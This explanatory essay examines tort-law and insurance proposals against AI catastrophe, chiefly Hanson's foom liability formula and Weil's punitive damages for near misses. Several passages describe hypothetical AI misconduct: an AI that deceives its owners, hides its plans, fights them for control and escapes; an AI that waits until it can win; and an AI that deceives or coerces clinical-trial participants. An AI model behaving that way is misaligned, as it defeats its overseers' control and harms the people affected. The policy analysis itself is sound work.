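# Foom liability and other market instruments proposed against AI catastrophe

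## How liability deters harm, and why very large harms escape it

Foom liability is a proposal to make an AI's owners pay extra damages when it causes an accident that looks like the start of a runaway. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control before anyone reacts. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed foom liability in 2023 in *Foom Liability*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He is less worried than many people about extreme AI disasters in the near term, but would still guard against them.

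The proposal resembles several others: compulsory insurance for AI developers, bonds whose holders lose their money if a disaster happens, markets that estimate the odds of catastrophe, and protection from lawsuits for firms that pass a private inspection. All rely on prices and private judgement rather than bans and permits. Their backers hold different views of the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who wants to use lawsuits in much the same way as Hanson, takes the chance of human extinction seriously and explained why in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

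Any scheme that relies on damages is limited by what a company can pay, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than that. Economists studied this problem in ordinary accidents long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Negligence and strict liability

An externality is a harm that falls on someone outside a transaction. In Weil's example, OpenAI sells a product, a customer uses it, and a third person gets hurt. The price doesn't reflect that person's loss, so neither buyer nor seller has a financial reason to avoid it. Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, can give the company a reason by making it pay. This works best when the harm is concentrated on a few people. For pollution that hurts everyone a little, Weil would consider a tax instead.

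Courts use two main liability rules. Under negligence, a person pays for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. This rule covers most accidents, including car crashes. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even if they were careful. US courts apply strict liability mainly to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting.

Much of the economic theory of these rules comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that, in the simplest case, both rules lead people to take the right amount of care. The rules differ when courts have incomplete information. To apply negligence, a court has to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the defendant took. Under strict liability, it only has to measure the harm and establish who caused it. Nobody yet knows what proper care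 against foom would look like, so Hanson would apply strict liability to it, as the law does to dynamite and pet tigers.

The other difference between negligence and strict liability is their effect on how much of an activity people do. Some accidents happen despite good care. Under negligence, victims bear the cost of these accidents, so a careful manufacturer leaves that cost out of its prices and sells more than it should. A strictly liable manufacturer has to include it. With AI, the corresponding decision is whether to train or release a system at all. Weil wants a company that cannot tell whether its system is safe to consider waiting six months for better tools, but liability that depends only on precautions gives the company little reason to wait.

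### The model of care

Let x stand for the amount of care a firm takes, c(x) for what that care costs, p(x) for the probability of an accident, and H for the harm if one occurs. More care lowers p(x), but each further step lowers it by less. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises

c(x) + p(x)H,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that point, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable firm that can pay H in full faces the same sum and picks the same x. No official has to know what precautions exist or what they cost.

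Now give the firm assets of A, with A smaller than H. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof: unable to pay the damages a court might award, and so undeterred by the part that cannot be paid. The firm therefore minimises

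c(x) + p(x)min(H, A),

where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose an AI company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion harm, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year (0.05% of $1 trillion). If the company can lose at most $100 billion, the precaution would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $50 million a year.

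| Yearly cost of care plus expected loss | Without the precaution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $1,000 million | $700 million |
| To the company | $100 million | $250 million |

The company declines the precaution. It need not be reckless or doubt the danger to do so, since the calculation assumes it uses the same probabilities as everyone else. Under strict liability, the precaution would be worth its cost only to a company with more than $400 billion to lose.

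A negligence rule deters better in this case, which weakens the argument for strict liability for AI. If courts treat the $200 million precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The precaution then eliminates the company's whole expected payment, rather than half of it as under strict liability, so assets of $200 billion are enough to make it worthwhile. Shavell proved that, in general, a lack of assets weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability. But this advantage depends on courts being able to determine what reasonable care was, and Hanson prefers strict liability because he doubts that they can.

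The model so far leaves out how spending on care reduces the money victims could collect. Shavell found that this could in theory lead a poor firm to take too much care, though not when accidents are as unlikely as in this example.

Limited assets can also encourage firms to enter a dangerous business. Shavell described an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because its own expected penalty is small. Such firms are also reluctant to buy insurance. A person with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average return buys no cover, which is one reason some proposals would make insurance compulsory.

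A tax reduces this problem, because a firm pays it before any accident and pays only the expected harm. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 cannot pay for a $1 million harm, but if the harm has a 1% chance of happening, it can pay a $10,000 tax. The AI company above could likewise afford $1 billion a year, which is 0.1% of $1 trillion. But whoever sets the tax has to settle on a probability of catastrophe, and people's estimates differ by large factors. By contrast, under strict liability a court can wait and measure the harm that happened.

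A harm is uninsurable if no defendant or insurer could pay for it, or if no court would be working afterwards. Extinction is the extreme case, but smaller harms also qualify. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, which is uninsurable. Trout (2024) notes that governments have historically acted as insurers of last resort for uninsurable risks short of extinction, as with reinsurance against terrorism. This compensates victims but does not by itself make the firm more careful.

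### Punitive damages and the chance of escape

Compensatory damages make up for the harm the victim suffered. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of these, to punish or to deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts aiming to deter should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

The size of the award then follows from arithmetic. If q is the probability that an injurer who ought to pay is in fact held liable, the total damages should be

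D = H/q.

If an injurer has probability q of being caught for causing harm H, setting damages at H/q makes its expected payment q × H/q = H. A firm that dumps waste at night and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught should therefore pay $40 million for a $10 million spill if it is caught. If it causes the same damage in plain view, it should pay $10 million, because higher damages would lead it to take excessive precautions and give up useful business.

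American courts do not follow this formula. They consider how reprehensible the conduct was, and under current law, Weil says, a plaintiff generally has to show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages. The Constitution also limits the size of these awards, as the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against a Utah driver, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The driver and his wife sued, and Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It relied partly on testimony that the insurer's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case out of 50,000. Polinsky and Shavell's formula would multiply the $1 million by 50,000, for total damages of $50 billion. Polinsky was among those who filed briefs urging the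 Supreme Court to reverse the award. The Court found even $145 million excessive, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy due process.

Even if a legislature removed that limit, the multiplier would not work for the largest harms. A firm with assets A pays min(H/q, A), so raising the award above A adds no deterrence. A $1 trillion harm would exhaust the assets of the company in the example even without the multiplier. After an extinction no one is left to sue, so q is zero and H/q is undefined. Hanson and Weil both get around this by attaching the extra damages to near misses, which are accidents that caused harm the firm could pay for but could have gone much worse.

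It is also unclear how much punitive damages change behaviour in practice. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared US states with and without them on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. That is a concern for any policy that relies on them, but the comparison may understate their effect, because a company that does business nationwide faces punitive damages in most places whatever the law of one state. Trout more specifically doubts their use for risks that would harm many people at once, because the signal is so noisy that firms may find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

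### Liability or regulation

If damages cannot cover the worst cases, a government can regulate instead of relying on liability, or use both. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gave four grounds for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

The case for liability over regulation is stronger when companies understand their own activity better than officials do. Weil applies this argument to AI. He thinks that even the leading laboratories do not know how to build safe systems, and he would rather put the burden of finding out on them than wait for a government to write the correct procedure. Liability has a limit here, because a company acts on its own estimate of the risk. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion will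 spend almost nothing to prevent it, even if it could pay for all the damage.

Regulation has the advantage when injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may escape being sued, because a safety rule applies before the accident and does not depend on anyone's assets. Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts start work only after a harm, while a regulator has to check firms whether or not they ever hurt anyone. The saving is largest when harm is unlikely.

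Catastrophic AI risk therefore gives reasons for both liability and regulation. Shavell thought existing practice was broadly sensible in using liability for the typical tort and direct regulation for many serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), concludes that neither is always better and that using them together is generally best, because regulators lack information and liability deters less when firms escape suit or cannot pay. Both camps in the AI debate could use this conclusion.

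Proposals to regulate AI often call for a pause or licensing. A pause would temporarily forbid companies to train systems above some level of capability. Licensing would require companies to get an agency's approval before training or releasing such systems. Either could prevent a disaster so large that no court would survive to hear the case. Both also have drawbacks that begin immediately. A pause delays medicines and other goods by the same amount whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in ten million.

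Liability costs less when the danger is smaller. The company with $100 billion to lose expects to pay $100 million a year if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and $10,000 if it is one in ten million. This appeals to Hanson, an economist who doubts the forecasts of doom. He writes that he dislikes "policy being sensitive to my or anyone else's risk estimates", and looks for rules that bring large benefits if the risk of foom is high and cost little if it is low.

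The low-cost half of that claim is easier to defend, provided that courts do not set the extra damages far above the expected harm. The other half is harder to defend because the cap on what a firm can lose matters most when the possible harm is greatest. It depends on near misses being common enough, and similar enough to the real disaster, that a company avoiding near misses also avoids the disaster.

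The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey first saw Hanson's proposal as a nearly total ban on artificial general intelligence, but came to favour it as a modest improvement on any likely pause. In a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as Hanson's, *Foom Liability*, he argued that whoever has to pay for the damage has more reason to study the risk carefully than politicians or industry committees do, and that liability is less likely than regulation to protect established companies from new ones.

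## Robin Hanson's foom liability

Hanson made his proposal in April 2023, during an argument about whether to halt AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a six-month moratorium. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, had called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson opposed both in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expected companies to test their AIs heavily, since they and their customers would bear most of the cost of a failure, and he compared the worst failures to military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners. But he conceded that where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the company itself, he would extend liability law and maybe require insurance. Later that month he developed this concession into a policy proposal on Overcoming Bias.

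### The runaway and its near misses

In Hanson's version of foom, someone gives an AI the task of improving itself, and it finds a new method far better than any before it. The method stays secret, works across a very wide range of tasks, and keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude. The AI also becomes an agent with its own values, which change radically. Its owners notice nothing worrying, or do nothing about it, until the AI can hide its plans or escape their control, after which it keeps growing and eventually kills everyone.

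Hanson thinks almost every step in the foom scenario is unlikely. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* he put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent". Sudden large advances are rare, and so are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features should be rarer still. He also doubts that owners who closely monitor a profitable and powerful machine would miss a radical change in its values.

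That last doubt is open to challenge. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, one participant argued that an AI's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners overlook its early growth, because it isn't superintelligent yet. Another replied that it doesn't have to be superintelligent to go unnoticed, since developers have little idea what their models can do before, during or for some time after training. An incident in July 2026 supports the reply. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

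Hanson's remedy also depends on the length of the chain. Because a foom needs so many things to happen together, he expects many near misses for every complete one. An AI might try to hide its plans or seize control and fail, or it might succeed at both but lack abilities broad enough to threaten humanity. If the law charged owners for such accidents, and charged more the closer the miss, owners trying to avoid the charges would also make the full catastrophe less likely.

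Whether this works depends on how likely foom is. Suppose the chain has eight steps, each with an independent 50% chance of happening. All eight happen once in 256 tries and exactly seven happen eight times in 256, so there are eight very near misses for each catastrophe. If each step instead has a 90% chance, all eight happen 43% of the time and exactly seven happen 38% of the time, so catastrophes outnumber the nearest misses. Near misses are therefore plentiful if foom is improbable, as Hanson believes, but scarce if it is likely, as the people he was offering a compromise believe. Many of them also expect a sufficiently clever AI to wait until it is confident of winning, in which case there would be no failed attempts on record. Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that he could see the policy helping if it applied worldwide.

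### The formula

Hanson's remedy combines strict liability, punitive damages and required insurance. He would apply strict liability to AI because it is unfamiliar, but US courts generally require an activity to be abnormally dangerous. Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", an older term for much the same category.

The insurance requirement would make anyone at substantial risk of liability prove that they could pay, but Hanson does not say how much cover they would need. Cover may be hard to find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. If nobody will sell the required cover, the requirement becomes a ban for any company that can't prove it could pay from its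 own funds.

For the punitive damages, Hanson gives a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the owner owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum of money, greater than zero, that the formula adds to the harm. F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of conditions, out of a list of eight, that contributed to causing the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It was agentic, meaning that it took actions towards a goal and did not just answer questions.
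- It could handle a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners were negligent in monitoring it.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Hanson left M and F open, hoping that people who agreed on the form of the policy could then argue about the numbers. Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3, and an AI does $50 million of harm (H). M and H add up to $60 million, and each condition that applies triples that amount. Four conditions multiply it by 81, and eight multiply it by 6,561.

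| Conditions that contributed (N) | Damages if F = 3 | Damages if F = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 million | $120 million |
| 2 | $540 million | $240 million |
| 3 | $1.62 billion | $480 million |
| 4 | $4.86 billion | $960 million |
| 5 | $14.6 billion | $1.92 billion |
| 6 | $43.7 billion | $3.84 billion |
| 7 | $131 billion | $7.68 billion |
| 8 | $394 billion | $15.4 billion |

Lowering F from 3 to 2 cuts the four-condition award to about a fifth and the eight-condition award to about a twenty-sixth. Which value is better depends partly on how much the owner can pay. If F were 3, a company that can lose at most $100 billion would pay the same for seven conditions as for eight, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the eighth. If F were 2, its bill would keep rising through the eighth condition, but a four-condition accident would cost it less than $1 billion. American courts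 would object to either value once enough conditions were met. With F at 3 and only three conditions, the punitive part is 31 times the victims' loss, far above the single-digit ratio that the Supreme Court favours.

M matters most when an AI behaves alarmingly but does little damage. If six conditions contributed to a $10,000 harm and F is 3, the owner would owe $7.3 million without M and $7.3 billion with M at $10 million. The larger amount makes sense if the loss was small by luck and the conditions are a better guide to the danger than the loss is.

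Even the largest awards in the table fall far short of the cost of extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion. Awards of $394 billion would add up to that only if there were about 200,000 near misses with all eight conditions for every extinction. It's hard to believe that people would stop such an AI 200,000 times for each time they failed. The formula could still make companies much more careful than they would be if they owed only compensation, but with these values it would not make them as careful as the cost of extinction warrants.

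### Where the money goes

The post did not originally specify who would receive the damages. In June 2024 Hanson added that the people harmed should get "not much more than D", with the rest going to a much more diffuse recipient. D is the entire award, so he presumably meant H, the harm they suffered. He did not name that recipient, but a national treasury would fit.

He gave no reason for the change either, but a good reason is that victims who kept everything would profit from an accident. People who lost $50 million in a four-condition accident would collect $4.86 billion, so they would have little reason to protect themselves from the AI and some reason to provoke it. A dishonest customer might stage an accident. Paying victims roughly what they lost removes the temptation, and spreading the remainder over millions of people means that none of them gains enough to try to cause an accident.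 The company still pays the full D, so its incentive to take care stays the same.

However, this gives the victim no reason to pay to prove, for example, that an AI's values had changed. Proving that could take years of expert testimony, and the victim would get about $50 million regardless. Hanson's wording allows a small bonus for the victim, which would help. The victim and the company could also settle privately. A settlement of $500 million would give the victim ten times the loss and save the company more than $4 billion, at the expense of the diffuse recipient. Someone representing that recipient would need a say in any settlement.

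### Whether a near miss needs a victim

"Near miss" usually means that nobody got hurt, so some readers took Hanson to be proposing liability for accidents that hadn't happened. In a comment on McCluskey's post about the idea, one reader objected that liability is for harms, not risks, and asked for an example from any other field in which a harmless near miss led to a lawsuit. Another answered that the proposal covers real harms that fall short of extinction but have some of the same causes. For example, if a company lets an AI send emails without supervision, the same lapse could allow a fraud, whose victims could sue, or help an AI start a pandemic.

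When someone asked for a usable definition of a near miss, Hanson replied that it is any event in which one party causes another a harm it had a duty to avoid, an AI mediates the harm, and at least one of the eight conditions is present. So the proposal adds damages to lawsuits over actual injuries. The first reader dropped most of the objection after understanding this.

But the definition makes the bill jump abruptly. If an AI takes over its owner's data centre and is shut down before it hurts anyone, the owner owes no damages. If it first does $10,000 of harm to one outsider, and six conditions contributed, the owner owes $7.3 billion. A company can't know in advance which of these will happen, so it still has a reason to be careful. But the incentive is weak if most of the serious near misses happen inside laboratories, where no outsider is harmed and able to sue.

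One commenter on Hanson's post argued that there might be hardly any accidents harmful enough for someone to sue but small enough for the multiplier to matter. Staff may stop a dangerous AI before it hurts anyone, in which case nobody can sue. Or the AI may release a pathogen that kills half the population, in which case the company is bankrupt whatever the multiplier. The formula affects behaviour only through accidents between these extremes. Hanson's examples of failed deception and failed escapes could well be such accidents, but his argument doesn't show that most of them would be.

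The policy also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about near misses, and one commenter thought this incentive would be strong. Someone replied that a company can't count on keeping near misses secret, so the way to avoid being caught is to have fewer of them. This only partly answers the worry, because it assumes that outsiders find out often enough. The formula has no term for the chance that they don't, unlike Polinsky and Shavell's rule, which divides the harm by the probability of being held liable. Reporting rules could help, but companies don't always have to report such incidents, as the title of Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) indicates.

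### Eight yes-or-no questions

Weil discussed the formula with Hanson and told AXRP that its purpose was to limit the discretion of judges and juries. That purpose is reasonable, since juries left to themselves may produce erratic awards, and a company can plan better around a published formula. But Weil doubts that this formula would achieve it. He finds the formula fairly arbitrary, points out that many of its conditions aren't binary, and asks what a court should do with an AI that is "sorta kinda self-improving".

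The exponent magnifies that problem. Suppose both sides agree that four conditions contributed to the $50 million accident but dispute whether the AI was improving itself. With F at 3, finding that it was raises the damages from $4.86 billion to $14.6 billion. The jury no longer chooses the sum, but its answer to one vague question changes it by almost $10 billion. Hanson could allow fractions, so that half a condition multiplied the damages by about 1.7 instead of 3. That would make the jumps smaller, but it would also return to the jury much of the discretion the formula was meant to remove.

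To apply the negligent monitoring condition, a court has to decide how closely a careful owner would have watched the AI, which is the kind of judgement that strict liability was meant to avoid. The company would owe damages either way, but a finding of negligence would triple them.

Weil is also unpersuaded that every condition should have the same weight. If criminals use an AI agent for online fraud, and it acts by itself, deceives people, steals from them and is hardly watched by its owners, it meets four conditions. An AI that rewrites its own code, ends up with greatly changed values, deceives its owners and fights them for control also meets four. For the same harm, the damages are identical, although the second case looks much more like the beginning of a foom. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout discusses Weil's version of these damages and raises a more basic doubt,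 which is that harms that reliably accompany uninsurable risks might be hard to find at all.

Weil would have courts estimate the uninsurable risk directly, using his own formula, though he admits its variables are hard to estimate. He accepts that a simpler rule could be better if it followed the risk closely enough. He thinks judges are unlikely to impose a fixed formula on juries themselves, but a legislature could write one into a statute that juries would have to apply. A legislature could also give each condition its own multiplier, with a high one for fighting the owners and a low one for theft. That would address the objection to equal weights without making the formula harder to calculate.

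### Agents as ordinary products

Hanson wanted a policy that imposes little burden if foom is unlikely. When a commenter worried about the effect on industry, he replied that if near misses are rare, such lawsuits will also be rare and have only a modest effect. That was a fair answer in early 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that replied to questions. But it holds only if ordinary products don't meet the conditions, and as of late 2026 many of them meet at least one.

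Companies now sell agents for routine work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how insurers could cover them at scale, using incident data, standards, pricing and claims handling much as in other lines of insurance. For loss of control over the most advanced systems, it suggests special instruments such as catastrophe bonds. Being agentic is therefore now a weak sign that a system is unusual, and so is a wide scope of tasks, since many agents run on general-purpose models. Whether a system is "self-improving" is harder to judge. AI now does part of the research at the companies that build it, but a model that writes code for its successor is not clearly improving itself in Hanson's sense.

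Suppose an AI purchasing agent places a wrong order, a mistake unrelated to foom, and costs a supplier $1 million. With M at $10 million and F at 3, the damages would be $33 million if a court counted only "agentic", and $297 million if it also counted "wide scope" and "self-improving".

Hanson's wording gives some protection here, because a condition counts only if it contributed to the harm. The agent's ability to write poetry played no part in the wrong order, so its wide scope shouldn't count. Self-improvement should count only if a change the AI had made to itself contributed to the mistake. But agents do almost all their harm by acting, so "agentic" would count nearly every time and become a surcharge on agents in general. Courts may also struggle to establish which conditions contributed. Li, an actuary, notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that an agent's audit trail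 is thin and that the same instructions can produce different actions.

Dropping "agentic" from the list would remove the surcharge for most products, but a wrong order would still cost the owner an extra $10 million unless the law also waived M when no condition applied. A smaller M would lower the penalty for ordinary mistakes but weaken the formula in the cases where Hanson most needs it. If M were $10,000, the wrong order would cost about $3 million even with "agentic" counted, but the alarming accident with six conditions and $10,000 of harm would cost only $14.6 million instead of $7.3 billion. A legislature could avoid this problem by adding M only when several conditions contributed.

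Groups of agents create a further problem, which another commenter pointed out in 2023. Because damages grow exponentially with the number of conditions met, an owner would owe less by spreading the conditions over several AIs. If one AI meets four conditions and does $50 million of harm, its owner owes $4.86 billion. If two AIs meet two conditions each and do $25 million of harm each, the owner owes $630 million in total, provided the court treats them as separate cases. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to a combination of agents built on two of its models. A court applying the formula to a case like that would first have to decide how many AIs and how many accidents were involved.

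## Gabriel Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Hanson's eight conditions are a rough guide to how bad a catastrophe the company risked and how likely it was. Weil would have the court estimate both directly and base punitive damages on them. He proposed this in January 2024 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article that cites Hanson's post. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil thinks a liability system that ignored disasters too large for anyone to compensate would miss most of the expected harm from AI.

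Weil's usual example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. Some participants fall badly ill and sue. The company can pay for their injuries, but it was lucky that the harm wasn't worse. Perhaps the AI cared only about finishing the trial, or was too short-sighted to wait for a better opportunity. The company presumably thought the AI was safe when it deployed it, so it couldn't have been confident that a failure would be this mild. Weil would make the company pay for the injuries and also for the catastrophe it risked.

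### The formula

Weil explains his formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning the probability of each uninsurable catastrophe times its size, added up over all the catastrophes the company risked.
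- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total payable harm to expect from the company's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the payable harms.

The elasticity measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff would also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

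Suppose N is $2 billion and the AI does $20 million of payable harm. Half of that comes from deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 1, and half from arithmetic mistakes in other patients' doses, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. The deceived patients share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages and the others share about $333 million. These add up to N, because the elasticities only determine how the victims divide it. If the AI had only made arithmetic mistakes, EP and EA would be equal and those patients would share the whole $2 billion, even though their injuries had little to do with the catastrophe.

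To illustrate the risks that go into N, Weil gave AXRP the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with eight billion people alive, to 8,000. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, these come to $1 billion and $80 billion, so N is $81 billion. The extinction risk makes up almost 99% of the total despite being a hundred times less likely. A jury might arrive at less, because American tort judgments leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it and so tend to value a death somewhat lower than regulators do. Weil calls this omission a quirk that the law should fix. On the other hand, the $81 billion leaves out future generations, whose loss he also wants companies to take into account.

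Weil (2024) put numbers on the clinical trial in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, a reply to three critics who wanted to rely mainly on regulation. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. N is therefore $2 billion, and each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

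This example assumes that the accident was certain. If there was only a 10% chance of one, a company that pays $2 billion after an accident and nothing otherwise expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm expected in advance, as Weil defines it. CT is then $1 million (10% of $10 million), the punitive damages rise to $20 billion, and the company expects to pay the full $2 billion. Polinsky and Shavell make the same correction by dividing by the chance of being held liable. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system caused, which is easier to measure. With that shortcut, the company pays too little whenever the accident was unlikely.

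Under the full correction, the award in the $81 billion example would be $810 billion if the chance of an accident was 10%. A company that can lose at most $100 billion could pay its full share only if an accident was at least 81% likely.

### Where uninsurable harm begins

A court using the formula needs a cutoff between payable harms and uninsurable ones. Weil's paper set it at $1 trillion, or 100,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. That is a hundred times the maximum coverage of insurance policies, which is roughly $10 billion.

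The scheme could leave out disasters that cost more than the owner can pay but less than the cutoff. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of killing 50,000 people, a harm of $500 billion, and its owner can lose at most $100 billion. Society's expected loss is $5 billion. If the cutoff is $1 trillion, the court treats this disaster as payable and leaves it out of N, so the owner faces an expected loss of only $1 billion. If the cutoff is $10 billion, the whole $5 billion goes into N.

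Weil told AXRP that he would start at the lower end and let companies prove they can cover more. A company that bought a $100 billion policy would raise its own cutoff to $100 billion. This seems better than the figure in his paper because it doesn't count money that neither the companies nor their insurers have.

### What the law would have to change

Weil thinks the easiest change is to apply strict liability. He argues that training and releasing AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals already fits the definition of an abnormally dangerous activity, but he doesn't expect courts to put any kind of software development in that category unless someone persuades them that AI is as risky as he thinks.

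Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives reasons to doubt that they will. A Yale law professor, he also worries about mass harm from AI, but he prefers negligence backed by regulation. Courts have generally refused to apply the category to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes any activity in common usage, and dangerous AI abilities may become common as more companies catch up. Courts would also have to decide where to draw the line. An AI that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but Ramakrishnan asks what a court should do with one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. His point about sellers is weaker when a developer runs its own AI, because the developer is then the user.

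The two also disagree about whether strict liability is necessary. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. He expects courts to be just as narrow with AI and never to ask whether a company should have released the system at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do ask such questions about dangerous products. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If AI cases go the same way, victims could hold developers liable for negligence.

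Ramakrishnan also raises Shavell's problem of firms that can't pay. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 trillion has no reason to prefer a release with a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage to a more profitable one with a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Weil's punitive damages could give it one, because N is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other. This depends on a near miss occurring and the developer being able to pay.

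Punitive damages need a bigger legal change. Courts require malice or recklessness, which Weil explains as conduct so bad that "even a normal unreasonable person" wouldn't have done it. Most AI accidents would not qualify, but some might. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages under existing law if it defended its release by arguing that it had no way to reduce the danger. But the jury would then be punishing the company for its conduct, not charging it for a catastrophe that never happened. Trout writes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the latter would be an unprecedented use of these damages, and the change in doctrine would affect all of tort law.

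Weil would drop the malice requirement because, like Polinsky and Shavell, he thinks the main purpose of punitive damages is to deter. He admits that courts have ignored their argument. He suspects this is because many people see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, so it seems wrong to them to punish a company that was merely careless, or not even careless.

The last obstacle is that the Supreme Court might find punitive damages this large unconstitutional. In the clinical trial, they are 200 times the compensation. If the Court limited them to nine times, the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion, less than a twentieth of the risk. For a court to award $81 billion within that limit, the near miss would have to do $9 billion of damage. Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. He also told AXRP that a statute might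 satisfy part of the Court's concern by giving companies fair notice of what they could owe. But neither a state nor Congress can overrule the Court on the Constitution, so a statute alone might not be enough.

Weil would prefer a statute in any case. Liability changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects it, and courts can't announce a rule until someone has been hurt and has sued. Before the first accident, state legislatures could remove the malice requirement and declare AI development abnormally dangerous.

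### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil's scheme depends on near misses, which he calls warning shots. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that it would not work against uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce any. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he writes that if there are 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, because the damages for each warning shot need to cover only a thousandth of the cost. With 10 warning shots, they can cover only ten times the maximum.

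If companies can pay at most $1 trillion per warning shot, punitive damages can cover the $80 quadrillion cost of extinction only if there are at least 80,000 warning shots for each extinction. If they can pay only $10 billion, there must be at least eight million.

Weil told AXRP that the scheme doesn't need thousands of actual accidents, only a high probability that a dangerous system would have one before it caused a catastrophe. In principle it doesn't need any, because companies that expected to pay would work hard enough to avoid them. This is true, but damages for a risk of extinction above 1 in 80,000 would exceed $1 trillion, so even a company that was certain to have a warning shot first couldn't pay them. Weil accepts that a system with, for example, a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe would require an award too large to collect. His scheme suits systems that are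 probably safe but have a small chance of causing a disaster.

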